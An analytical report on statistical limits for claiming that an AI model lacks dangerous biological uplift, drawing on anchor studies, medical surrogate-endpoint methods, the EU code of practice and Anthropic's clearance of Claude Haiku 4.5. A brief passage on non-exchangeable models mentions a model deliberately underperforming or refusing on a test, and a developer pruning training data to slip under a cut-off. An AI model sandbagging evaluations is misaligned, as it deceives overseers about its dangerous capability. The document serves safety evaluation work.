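Going from three anchors to six reduces the prediction margin by 34 points. All further anchors together can reduce it by at most another 4.5. Most of the early gain comes from a better estimate of the scatter. A line through three points leaves one degree of freedom, so s could easily be very small by chance. To allow for that, the t multiplier is 6.31 with three anchors, compared with 2.13 with six. Over the same range, the factor for uncertainty in the line's height falls only from 1.15 to 1.08.

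Once a developer using the prediction limit has about six anchors, improving the cheap test helps more than adding anchors. With the same six anchors, a test that halved the scatter would raise the cut-off from 43.8 to 51.6, while unlimited anchors with the current test would raise it only to 48.3. More anchors would still help with the tolerance limit and with checking the assumptions. All these figures assume that the anchors are independent. A group of related models would count as fewer anchors than the number of models in it.

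Published data are still at the top of the table. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine results from public studies of harmful uplift, but gives uplift figures for several models on the same task for only two of them. Both come from Anthropic and cover three models each. For reconstructing a virus, the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. If evaluators fitted a line to those three figures, a 95 percent prediction limit would lie more than seven residual standard deviations above the line.

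The ratios also seem to be noisy. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1 for drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, but a later card reported 1.5 for the same model. That difference of 0.6 is more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the later card, whose uplifts were 1.5 and 2.5.

Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated cancer trials in which the treatment's effects on tumour progression and survival had a correlation of 0.85. They counted how often the surrogate threshold effect, which is calculated like a cut-off score, would support a conclusion about survival when only a few trials were available. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut both progression and death rates by 30 percent, a 95 percent prediction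 interval supported a conclusion only about 40 percent of the time, or about 60 percent without a correction to the variance. With the correction, it took ten such trials to support a weaker conclusion, based on an 80 percent interval, 80 percent of the time.

Buch and Schönstein, who work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, ask whether a less conservative method would help, such as using the point estimate instead of the prediction limit. That would clear more drugs, or more AI models, but it would mean using the fitted line with no safety margin. A method's low success rate with five studies is a reason to collect more evidence, and doesn't show that the limit is in the wrong place.

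*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* makes a related proposal for AI models. Evaluators would predict uplift from several benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast exceeded a set threshold. This trigger again uses only the fitted line and ignores the uncertainty around it. But the paper also calls for shared forecasting tools that quantify their uncertainty, so evaluators could use an upper limit instead of the forecast without changing the rest of the plan.

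Using several benchmarks can greatly increase the prediction multiplier when there are few anchors, because each benchmark needs its own slope and takes one degree of freedom. With six anchors, the multiplier at the average scores is 2.30 with one benchmark, 2.54 with two, 3.15 with three and 6.82 with four. A second benchmark therefore narrows the limit only if it reduces s by more than 9 percent, and a set of four only if it reduces s by about two thirds. With five benchmarks, the fit passes through all six anchors exactly, so the scatter cannot be estimated. Evaluators could avoid both problems by combining the benchmarks into one score before they look at the uplift results.

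### When a low score stops helping

A developer naturally expects a model with a very low score to be easy to clear. With few or noisy anchors, this can be false. Moving one point down the cheap test lowers the fitted value by the slope. It also moves the new model farther from the average anchor, where errors in the slope matter more. Far below the average, each further point adds about t × s/√Sxx to the allowance for uncertainty. If

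t × s / √Sxx > slope

then the allowance eventually grows faster than the line falls. The upper limit reaches a minimum and rises again at lower scores. If that minimum is above the harm threshold, no score can clear a model.

The condition is equivalent to g being greater than 1, and it means that the slope fails a one-sided significance test at the chosen level. The anchors then don't rule out a flat relation, or even one in which higher scores go with less uplift, so a low score is no reassurance that uplift is low.

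The six invented anchors do not have this problem at the 95 percent level, where t × s/√Sxx is 0.072, well below the slope of 0.206. At the stricter 99.9 percent level, t is 7.17 and t × s/√Sxx is 0.242. This exceeds the slope, so the prediction limit clears no model at any score.

Anchors with similar scores can cause the same failure, and they are quite likely in practice because evaluators will usually want to study the current leading models. If the six anchors had scores of 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50, with the same fitted line and scatter, Sxx would fall from 1,750 to 70, and t × s/√Sxx would be 0.359. The prediction limit would be below 10 points only for scores between 32.1 and 43.6. A developer could clear a model that scored 40 but not one that scored 25, whose limit would be 10.8.

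This result is hard to accept as advice because few people believe that the weaker model is more dangerous. Evaluators can assume that models with lower scores don't tend to give more uplift, in which case the limit at 43.6 also applies to every lower score. This assumption comes from outside the anchor studies, so the safety case should state it. It is plausible for broad tests of biological knowledge but less plausible for a test on which a model can score low by refusing to answer. A better solution is to include at least one weak and one strong model among the anchors, which increases Sxx at no extra cost per study.

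When the slope is not significant, the exact method in Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's package gives no finite interval and warns that the line is "not well determined". The package also offers an approximate method, the Wald interval, which treats g as zero and always produces finite limits. For the six invented anchors, the approximation changes the prediction cut-off only slightly, from 43.8 to 43.0. But when the slope is poorly determined, it can return an ordinary-looking cut-off at a score where the real limit exceeds the threshold.

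### A minimum R-squared of 0.25

Evaluators might try to avoid such cases by requiring a minimum R-squared. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests 0.25 for predicting results on one task from results on another. An appendix to the paper uses a weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy task and uplift on the target task, which is an R-squared of about 0.06. The paper sets no minimum for its forecasts across models. Evaluators who want one could easily borrow the R-squared of 0.25, so we should calculate what that would allow.

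If six anchors had the same scores as A to F and the same overall spread of outcomes, but the line accounted for only a quarter of the variation, the slope would fall to 0.108 and s would rise to 3.92. The left-hand side of the condition would then be 0.200, almost twice the slope. The prediction limit would be lowest at a score of about 16, where it would be 14.6 points, so no score would bring it below the 10-point threshold.

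The confidence limit is below 10 only for scores between 27.3 and 39.7, and it never falls below 9.9. A developer using it could therefore clear a model that scored 35 but not one that scored 20. With the Wald approximation, the developer would miss this problem and set the cut-off at 12.6, where the actual confidence limit is 10.8.

This calculation uses the in-sample R-squared, computed on the same anchors used to fit the line, but the proposal requires the stricter out-of-sample R-squared. If the misses of A to F kept their pattern but grew until the in-sample R-squared was 0.25, predicting each model from the other five would give an out-of-sample R-squared of −0.71. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average outcome. These anchors would correctly fail the proposed test.

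If the anchors just meet the out-of-sample standard, with an R-squared of exactly 0.25, the same pattern of misses gives an in-sample value of 0.67. The prediction limit then has a cut-off of 25.0, compared with 61.9 for the line alone, and only A among the anchored models would pass. The out-of-sample standard would therefore exclude the worst relations, but a relation that barely meets it supports an inability claim only for very weak models.

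For six anchors with this spread, the in-sample R-squared must exceed 0.53 for the 95 percent prediction limit to keep falling at low scores. It must reach about 0.63 for the limit to clear a model that scores 20, the lowest score among the anchors.

More anchors don't remove the difficulty. With unlimited anchors the two kinds of R-squared agree, and s divided by the slope depends only on R-squared and the spread of the scores:

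s / slope = standard deviation of the scores × √(1/R² − 1)

The scores of A to F have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With an R-squared of 0.25, the 95 percent prediction margin is 49 points, about half the scale. The margin falls to 28 points at an R-squared of 0.5 and to 16 points at 0.75.

Medical researchers generally ask for an R-squared above 0.25. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, classed an R-squared of 0.25 or less as "poor" and one up to 0.5 as "moderate". IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) rejects surrogates with a correlation of 0.7 or less, an R-squared of about 0.49. But its literature review found no generally accepted threshold that proves validity, and concluded that correlation alone is not enough.

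R-squared also depends on things that have little to do with safety. Evaluators can raise it by adding one very weak model and one very strong one, without changing the scatter around the line. According to *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, the surrogate threshold effect is more robust to measurement error than R-squared is. A developer would do better to publish the cut-off than R-squared, because the cut-off already accounts for the scatter, the slope, the number of anchors and their spread. An out-of-sample R-squared is still useful for rejecting a benchmark before anyone spends time calculating a limit.

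### Uncertainty in the new model's score

The cut-off applies to the new model's score, which has its own error. IQWiG's rule for the equivalent problem in medicine is to compare the threshold with the confidence interval for a new drug's effect on the surrogate, instead of with the single best estimate. If the whole 95 percent interval is beyond the threshold, and the validation studies are highly reliable, the drug company has at most "proof" of an effect on survival. If only the 80 percent interval is beyond it, the company has at most an "indication". If nobody can calculate a threshold for a surrogate that is moderately correlated with survival, the effect counts as not proven. An AI developer whose limit never falls below the harm threshold should likewise treat its inability claim as not proven.

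*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (Castro, Paganelli and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to prostate cancer. The surrogate was the time until scans showed the cancer growing or the patient died. Ten trials gave an R-squared of 0.65 and a threshold hazard ratio of 0.83. A new trial therefore predicts a survival benefit only if the upper confidence limit of its hazard ratio for the surrogate is below 0.83. A drug with an estimated ratio of 0.75 and an interval reaching 0.88 would not qualify.

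Castro and colleagues say their method has good predictive accuracy, but their check is less reassuring than that suggests. They left out each trial in turn and found that 75 to 82 percent of the survival results, depending on which trials they included, fell within their 95 percent prediction intervals. With around ten trials, that is about two misses. Even if the intervals were wide enough, at least that many misses would happen by chance roughly 9 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that they are too narrow, but it is a reason for caution about a cut-off derived from them.

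For an AI model, the equivalent rule is to compare the cut-off with the upper limit of the interval for the model's score. Suppose the cheap test has 300 questions and the score is the percentage of correct answers. A model that scores 40 has a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of 44.7, so it fails the prediction limit's cut-off of 43.8. A model needs a score of about 39 or lower to pass, or about 41 or lower if the test has 1,000 questions. Adding questions costs little, so this part of the margin is the easiest to reduce.

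The rule can count the same error twice. Noise in the anchors' scores already makes the fitted slope shallower and the scatter wider, so the prediction limit already allows for noise in the new model's score if evaluators measured it in the same way. Using the top of the interval matters most when they measured the new model less carefully, for instance by running the test once when each anchor's score was an average of ten runs. Since evaluators can't always tell whether the measurements were equally careful, using the top of the interval is a sensible default. The two 5 percent error rates could add up to 10 percent in the worst case, although a model's true score will usually be well below the top of its interval.

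All these cut-offs depend on the fitted shape being right. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and Heeg (2026), in *Methods for evaluation of surrogate endpoints for health technology assessment decision making*, distinguish uncertainty about a relation's parameters from uncertainty about its structure, and suggest exploring both by recalculating the results under different scenarios. This is easy with six anchors. If uplift in the invented example grows by a constant percentage with each point of score, instead of by a constant amount, the prediction limit's cut-off moves only from 43.8 to 43.1. The change is small because the cut-off is in the middle of the anchored scores. Neither shape would reveal a sudden jump in uplift between two anchors, so a seventh anchor study may be most useful on a model that scores close to the cut-off.

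## Whether a new model behaves like the anchored ones

Every limit based on a fitted line assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the anchors. Conformal prediction requires the models to be exchangeable. The normal-theory limits require somewhat less, because they allow the new model to have an unusual score as long as its distance from the line comes from the same distribution as the anchors' distances. Developers release models in sequence and keep changing how they train them, so neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and the direction of the change matters most.

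A developer may wrongly clear a model that gives more uplift than anchored models with the same score. The score may be too low, for instance because the model deliberately underperforms on the test or refuses to answer. Even if the score is accurate, newer models may be more useful in ways the test doesn't measure, such as noticing that a novice has asked the wrong question. A developer can also create such a model by removing biology texts from the training data until the score falls below the 43.8 cut-off, since this may lower the score more than the uplift.

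A fairly small difference between new models and the anchors can substantially raise the share of models that exceed the harm threshold. If the fitted line and scatter are exactly right, about 1 percent of models scoring at the prediction limit's cut-off of 43.8 exceed the threshold. If new models give 2 points more uplift than the anchors did at the same score, 19 percent exceed it.

A new model that has trained on the test's questions is a harmless exception. Its score is too high for its real ability, so the line predicts too much uplift, and at worst the developer pays for an unnecessary trial. If the anchored models had trained on the questions instead, the line would predict too little uplift. Suppose that all six had scored 10 points too high for this reason. The correct cut-off would then be 33.8, and a new model scoring 43.8 would have an expected uplift of 8.8 points, not the 6.8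 that the line predicts. Evaluators can guard against this by retesting the anchored models on fresh questions, if those models are still available.

### Related anchors count for fewer

Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they may lie on the same side of the line. If n anchors come from several developers, with m models from each, and ρ is the correlation between the distances of two models from the same developer, then

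effective number of anchors = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, six models from two developers count as 6/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 3 unrelated models for estimating the height of the line. More models from the same two developers would hardly help, since 60 would count as 3.9 and the count could never exceed 4.

Related anchors also make the scatter look smaller than it is. With this correlation, a nominal 95 percent prediction limit at the average score would fail for 8 to 10 percent of new models from a third developer, depending on how the two developers' models are spread across the scores.

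In the invented example, A, C and E lie above the fitted line and B, D and F lie below it. Suppose one developer made the first three models and another made the rest. Parallel lines fitted to each developer's models would differ by 2.25 points of uplift at the same score, and the remaining scatter would fall from 1.41 to 0.58 points. The 95 percent prediction cut-off would be 46.3 for the first developer's next model and 56.3 for the second's. For a model from a third developer, evaluators would have only two examples of how developers differ, so the t multiplier would be 6.31. The prediction limit would then stay above 10 points throughout the anchored range, and the six results would support no cut-off for that model.

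A conformal bound has the same problem. If developers are exchangeable but models from the same developer are closely related, the ranking argument has only two independent cases. The highest guarantee for a third developer's model is then 67 percent, instead of the 86 percent that six unrelated anchors would allow.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing anchors from different developers. *Anchor Points* (2023) found something similar when predicting a different thing, a model's answers to a whole test based on its answers to a few questions. Correlations among the known models didn't carry over well to some unusual new ones, and the predictions worked best when the known models came from several families.

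### Predicting one AI test from others

There are too few anchor studies to check how well older models predict a newer model's uplift. The best available evidence comes from predicting a model's score on one automated test from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method, BENCHPRESS, estimates a general level for each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction for how well each model does on particular kinds of benchmark. Two numbers per model capture most of the variation. One is roughly the model's general capability, and the other reflects which kinds of task it does relatively well.

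When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BENCHPRESS predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BENCHPRESS could use only scores from models released earlier, plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, and errors for individual models ranged from 2.9 to 7.5. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score and 2.57 with ten.

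These figures make the predictions for new models look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so revealing ten set nearly half of its errors to zero by definition. Even so, the results suggest that a few measurements on a new model can provide much of the information about it that older models can't.

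An upper limit has to allow for large misses, however, and the median error gives little information about them. The 90 percent intervals were 27.0 points wide on average. If errors above and below the prediction are equally common, the top of such an interval is a one-sided 95 percent limit, on average 13.5 points above the prediction. Normally distributed errors with the same median would need only 11.3 points. Large misses are therefore more common than they would be under a normal distribution, probably in part because some benchmarks are much harder to predict than others.

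One experiment comes close to asking what more anchor studies would achieve. The researchers took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores and hid most of them. They then revealed the scores of 5 to 20 models on each benchmark and predicted ten others:

| Models with a known score | Median error (points) | Median width of the 80% interval (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
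| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 |

The intervals contained almost exactly 80 percent of the hidden scores in every row. Most of the improvement came from the first five extra models, much as the prediction limit improves little after the first few anchors. But even in the first row, BENCHPRESS used information that anchor studies lack. It also used scores on the other benchmarks, and it set the width of each interval from its errors on the other 22. Evaluators with a single laboratory outcome can't learn how large the errors usually are, because they have no similar outcomes to compare.

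The paper also examined which models are easy to predict. When models were divided into thirds by release date, the middle third predicted the newest third better than the oldest third did. Removing models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the new model's made predictions worse. Removing other models from the same developer had a weaker effect that missed the paper's strict threshold for significance. An anchor is therefore most useful if it is recent and resembles the new model, and a shared developer is only a rough guide to resemblance. Low-scoring models were also harder to predict, which is a problem for inability claims because they are about low-scoring models.

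*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts AI models' scores on expensive tests of long tasks carried out with software tools. It uses 14 models to fit a relation between those scores and scores on 100 questions selected from cheaper benchmarks. Predicting each model's scores from the other 13 models gave an average error of 3.8 points across four expensive tests. The predictions cost less than 1 percent as much as running the tests.

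The average error can be small even when the relation is weak, if the models' scores are close together. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software bugs, the average error was only 2.1 points, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61 (an R-squared of about 0.37). Eleven of the 14 models also had a relative from the same developer in the set, as with GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Codex, so most predictions could draw on a close relative. Leaving out a whole developer at a time would better test whether the relation holds for an unfamiliar developer.

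Song and colleagues warn that the method depends on the 14 models being representative of future ones. They expect larger errors for models with a very different design or training method, and recommend refreshing the set periodically. Refreshing it is easy with automated tests but slow if each measurement requires a laboratory trial.

### Why uplift is probably harder to predict

In these studies the AI model takes both the cheap test and the expensive one, but in an anchor study a person has to ask the model for help, understand the answer and carry it out. Benchmark questions are usually clear and complete, while novices often leave important details out of their prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Two models could therefore answer well-written questions equally well and still differ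 greatly in how much they help a novice.

Laboratory outcomes can also rise suddenly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. If the tasks are independent and 40 percent of novices succeed at each, 6.4 percent complete all three. If the rate for each task rises to 50 percent, 12.5 percent do, which is nearly twice as many. A straight line fitted to weaker models' results could therefore badly underestimate the uplift from a stronger model.

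Benchmarks also tend to correlate more with one another than with measures of safety. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with the benchmark most similar to it. The lowest such correlation, 0.62, was for a collection of safety tests. Those tests don't measure uplift, so this is only weak evidence that a harm outcome would be less closely tied to general capability.

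With few models, even a very high correlation can be weak evidence that two tests measure related abilities. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of economically useful work, and WideSearch, a test of search agents. Only five models had scores on both, all of them leading models that differed in general strength. The paper warns that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate under those conditions. Six anchor studies of leading models could likewise produce an equally high correlation with a cheap test that has little to do with helping novices.

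### What an old anchor is still worth

The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts, by Rodriguez and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence of how an anchor goes out of date. In the cloning step they re-examined, participants had to choose from 17 DNA fragments, and the DNA sequences alone were enough to determine the correct choice. A model with enough information should have been able to choose correctly for them.

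Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of fragments and four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original analysis implied.

If all 60 had received correct advice and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, since people who followed bad advice might also have been worse at laboratory work. But the transcripts show that mid-2025 models often gave the bad advice themselves, and 2026 models recommend the right fragments and method. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift.

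A model that gives better advice at one step may still be unable to guide someone through the whole procedure. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on complete cloning designs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall and passed 27 percent of the tasks that required developing a protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it failed 14 of those 50 tasks. The models could handle many individual operations but often failed to combine them into a workable plan. A novice can ask for help one step at a time, though, so a low score on complete plans doesn't rule out substantial uplift.

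Improvement in newer models does not by itself make an old anchor wrong, because the anchor still records how much a model with a given score on the cheap test helped novices. If that test includes problems like choosing fragments, a 2026 model will score higher than a 2025 model, and the line will predict more uplift from it. If the test lacks such problems, the two models could get the same score, and the line would predict the same uplift for both even though the newer one may provide more.

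Evaluators can check for this cheaply by giving the new model the questions that participants asked when the old model misled them. If the new model answers correctly but scores no higher than the old model on the cheap test, the old anchor probably understates the new model's uplift.

### Giving the anchors different weights

Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction for cases where the new model is not exchangeable with the anchors. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) deals with a change in the mix of scores. For example, the anchors may be mostly leading models, while the developer wants to clear mostly small models with low scores. Each anchor gets a weight equal to how common its score is among new models divided by how common it is among anchored ones. When evaluators rank the errors, those from anchors with larger weights count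 for more.

The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils. After they changed the mix of cases, ordinary 90 percent intervals covered only 82.2 percent of results. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8 percent. It varied more between repetitions, however, because the calculation relied mainly on fewer cases.

The usual measure of this cost is

effective number of anchors = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

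If anchors A to F had weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the six would count as 2.9 equally weighted anchors. The new model also gets a weight, which caps the guarantee that a finite limit can have. A model scoring 30 would have the same weight as B, or 16 out of a total of 79, so the cap would be 80 percent. For a model scoring 20, it would be 66 percent.

This method assumes that old and new models with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes, which is a greater problem for inability claims. It corrects for having more low-scoring models, but not for new models being more helpful than old ones at the same score.

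Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for that kind of change too. Evaluators choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each anchor in advance, with higher weights for the anchors they trust more, such as recent ones. They don't have to know exactly how the models have changed. The coverage is then at least

1 − α − the sum over all anchors of [wᵢ / (1 + sum of the weights)] × dᵢ

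Here α is the stated error rate and wᵢ is the weight on anchor i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the errors would change if anchor i and the new model swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the errors would always be enough to tell whether the swap had happened. For exchangeable models every distance is 0, so the weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage. On a long record of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 percent target for a substantial period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

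With six anchors, the bound gives little reassurance. Suppose evaluators already know the line and use all six anchors to measure the errors, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If new models give 1 point more uplift at the same score, each distance is 0.38 and, with equal weights, the guarantee falls from 86 to 53 percent. Actual coverage would be higher, at about 68 percent, but still far too low. The guarantee would fall just as far if new models gave 1 point less uplift, even though the limit would then be safer.

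Giving old anchors less weight reduces the loss from change but leaves less evidence. Suppose that three of the six anchors are recent models with no such shift:

| Weight on each old anchor | Highest guarantee without a shift | Guarantee with the 1-point shift |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 71% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |

Discarding the old anchors is best here. But if only one anchor were recent, discarding the other five would give a guarantee of 50 percent, while keeping them at full weight would give 58 percent. No weighting of six anchors gives a guarantee near 95 percent. Evaluators also can't tell which weighting is best without knowing the size of the shift, and they would need new anchor studies to measure it.

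A developer can instead add an allowance to the prediction limit in case new models behave differently. If new models might provide as much as 1 point more uplift than anchored models with the same score, the developer subtracts 1 point from the harm threshold before solving for the cut-off, which falls from 43.8 to 38.8. An allowance of 2 points lowers it to 33.6. The developer can't estimate the size of this allowance from the six anchors, but testing new models on the questions the old ones got wrong would give reviewers some basis for judging it.

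## How much error is acceptable, and what developers and regulators accept now

Most of the limits calculated so far allow a 5 percent error rate. The convention comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who in the 1920s found one in twenty a convenient cutoff for deciding that a result was not due to chance. He was writing about agricultural experiments, where a wrong conclusion about a fertiliser costs a farmer some money, and he added that anyone who wanted a stricter cutoff could use one in fifty or one in a hundred. For an inability claim, the right error rate depends on the burden of putting safeguards on a harmless model and the harm that could result from clearing a dangerous one.

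### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that safeguards for a new model would cost $2 million, including the lost value to biologists whose legitimate questions the model would refuse. Suppose also that releasing a model above the harm threshold without safeguards would cause $200 million of damage on average. Both figures are invented. If the model has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the expected damage is $10 million, five times the cost of the safeguards. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected damage is $1 million, and the safeguards cost more than they save. The two costs are equal at 1 percent. In general, a developer should clear a model only if

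chance of exceeding the threshold < cost of needless safeguards / cost of a missed danger

A cost ratio of 1 to 100 therefore calls for a 99 percent limit. The usual 95 percent limit is right only if a missed danger costs 20 times as much as needless safeguards. For the six invented anchors, the ratio changes the prediction limit's cut-off as follows:

| Cost ratio | Limit required | Cut-off score | Anchored models it would clear |
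|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 48.2 | A, B, C |
| 1 to 20 | 95% | 43.8 | A, B, C |
| 1 to 100 | 99% | 30.5 | A, B |
| 1 to 200 | 99.5% | 21.0 | A |
| 1 to 1,000 | 99.9% | none | none |

The rule assumes that the safeguards would prevent all the damage. If they prevented only half, they would be worth half as much, so the acceptable chance would double to 2 percent and the cut-off would rise from 30.5 to 37.1.

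To apply the rule, evaluators also need the chance that the particular model exceeds the threshold. If they know nothing about the line and the scatter beyond what the anchors show, they can use a prediction limit's error rate as that chance for a model exactly at the cut-off. A confidence limit's 5 percent error rate applies to the average relation, not to a single model. A model at the confidence limit's cut-off of 53.0 has about a 22 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, so a developer who clears it is acting as if a missed danger were less than five times as bad as needless safeguards. At the 95/95 tolerance limit's cut-off of 29.9, the chance is just under 1 percent, which suits a developer who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as needless safeguards.

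Doubt about the assumptions adds to these chances. If it adds more than 1 percentage point, no cut-off, however low, can meet a 1 percent standard, so the developer has to reduce the doubt or add the safeguards.

### Who pays for each mistake

The developer and its customers pay for needless safeguards, while most of the damage from a missed danger falls on other people, so a developer that considers only its own costs will accept too much risk. If it expected to pay $10 million of the $200 million, through lawsuits and lost business, its ratio would be 1 to 5. It would then accept an 80 percent limit, which raises the cut-off from 30.5 to 52.5. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the error rate, or at least to require developers to publish the cost ratio they used to choose it.

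Nobody knows the real ratio. The damage from a pathogen could far exceed $200 million, but even a model above the threshold may never help anyone cause an outbreak, so the average damage per model is extremely uncertain. Publishing a ratio would still be useful because reviewers could challenge it, whereas a developer who uses 95 percent by habit has also chosen a ratio without having to defend it.

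### A rule that no model can pass

If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as adding safeguards, the six anchors aren't enough to clear any model, even one that scores zero. The cheap test then can't affect the decision. Small developers would have to pay for safeguards or trials even for models that almost certainly can't help anyone build a weapon. They would also gain nothing by keeping a model's dangerous abilities low.

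The burden is also large at less extreme ratios. Models that score between 30.5 and 43.8 have between a 1 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If a hundred such models were released, a developer following the 99 percent limit would put safeguards on all of them, and at least 95 would probably be harmless. At the invented prices this would still be worthwhile, because the safeguards would cost $200 million in total and prevent between $200 million and $1 billion in damage.

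When a rule clears no models, the problem is the small number of anchors. With 20 anchors of the same spread and scatter, the 99.9 percent limit would have a cut-off of about 34. Relaxing the error rate until some models pass would hide the lack of evidence. It is better to keep the error rate, report that the present anchors can't support a claim at that level, and work out how many more studies would be needed. Meanwhile, a developer can run a direct trial on a model it particularly wants to release without safeguards.

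### The EU's safety margin

European regulators require a safety margin but leave its size to the developer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, and it applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then uses these tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin.

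The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The sources of risk may change, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The assessment may be unreliable, for example if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Safeguards may also fail. Measure 4.1 specifies no confidence level, type of statistical bound or minimum distance from a tier. Another measure allows companies to express risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so a company can comply without calculating a bound.

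A prediction limit would cover only part of what Measure 4.1 requires. It would account for how accurate similar assessments have been, which the scatter of the anchors around the line shows. The company needs a separate allowance for later improvements and weak testing, as it does for new models that behave differently from the anchored ones. Before release, it also has to describe its margins to the EU's AI Office and explain under what conditions its justification would no longer hold. The AI Office could use these reports to compare companies' margins, but only if the companies use comparable units.

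The chapter's opening principles cover both kinds of mistake. They call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and for safeguards that don't unduly reduce a model's usefulness in medicine. They also include the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. The European Commission doesn't specify how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, so two companies with the same evidence could reasonably choose very different margins.

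The chapter's second appendix has a more specific test, which comes close to an inability claim based on lightweight benchmark scores. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on every relevant benchmark of this kind, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluations for that risk. The company again must leave a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement error and missing information.

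This test uses a single reference model instead of a fitted relation, so it does not estimate how much uplift varies between models with equal scores. In the invented example, model D scored 50 and was below the harm threshold, but the prediction limit implies that a new model with the same score has about a 13 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. The reference model also does not need to have been through a laboratory trial. A model already on the market when the code appeared can qualify if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

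### How Anthropic cleared Claude Haiku 4.5

The closest real case of inferring from easily obtained scores that a model lacks a capability is Anthropic's decision on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at ASL-3 than at ASL-2. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ASL-2 safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter ones.

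For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no trials on people and no sessions with outside experts. The main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4, which already had ASL-2 safeguards. The biology tests covered laboratory protocols, DNA sequences, cloning, scientific figures and virology. They also included two long virology tasks and a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Most of the results are single scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

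| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 scored about the same overall on the screening test. Anthropic counted the first four rows as one evaluation and concluded that Haiku 4.5 was clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of five evaluations. It attributed Haiku 4.5's higher score on the first long task to a part about sequence design, and noted that the model did badly on the same part of the second task. It judged that the results together ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

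The system card gives no intervals for these scores, although it does for how often the model refuses harmful requests. Intervals would have helped readers judge the smaller gaps, such as 0.32 against 0.36 on virology questions. On a test with 300 questions, a gap of that size would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the two models' errors were independent, so it could easily be chance. The card also gives no numerical cut-offs for the biology tests and refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card for detailed thresholds.

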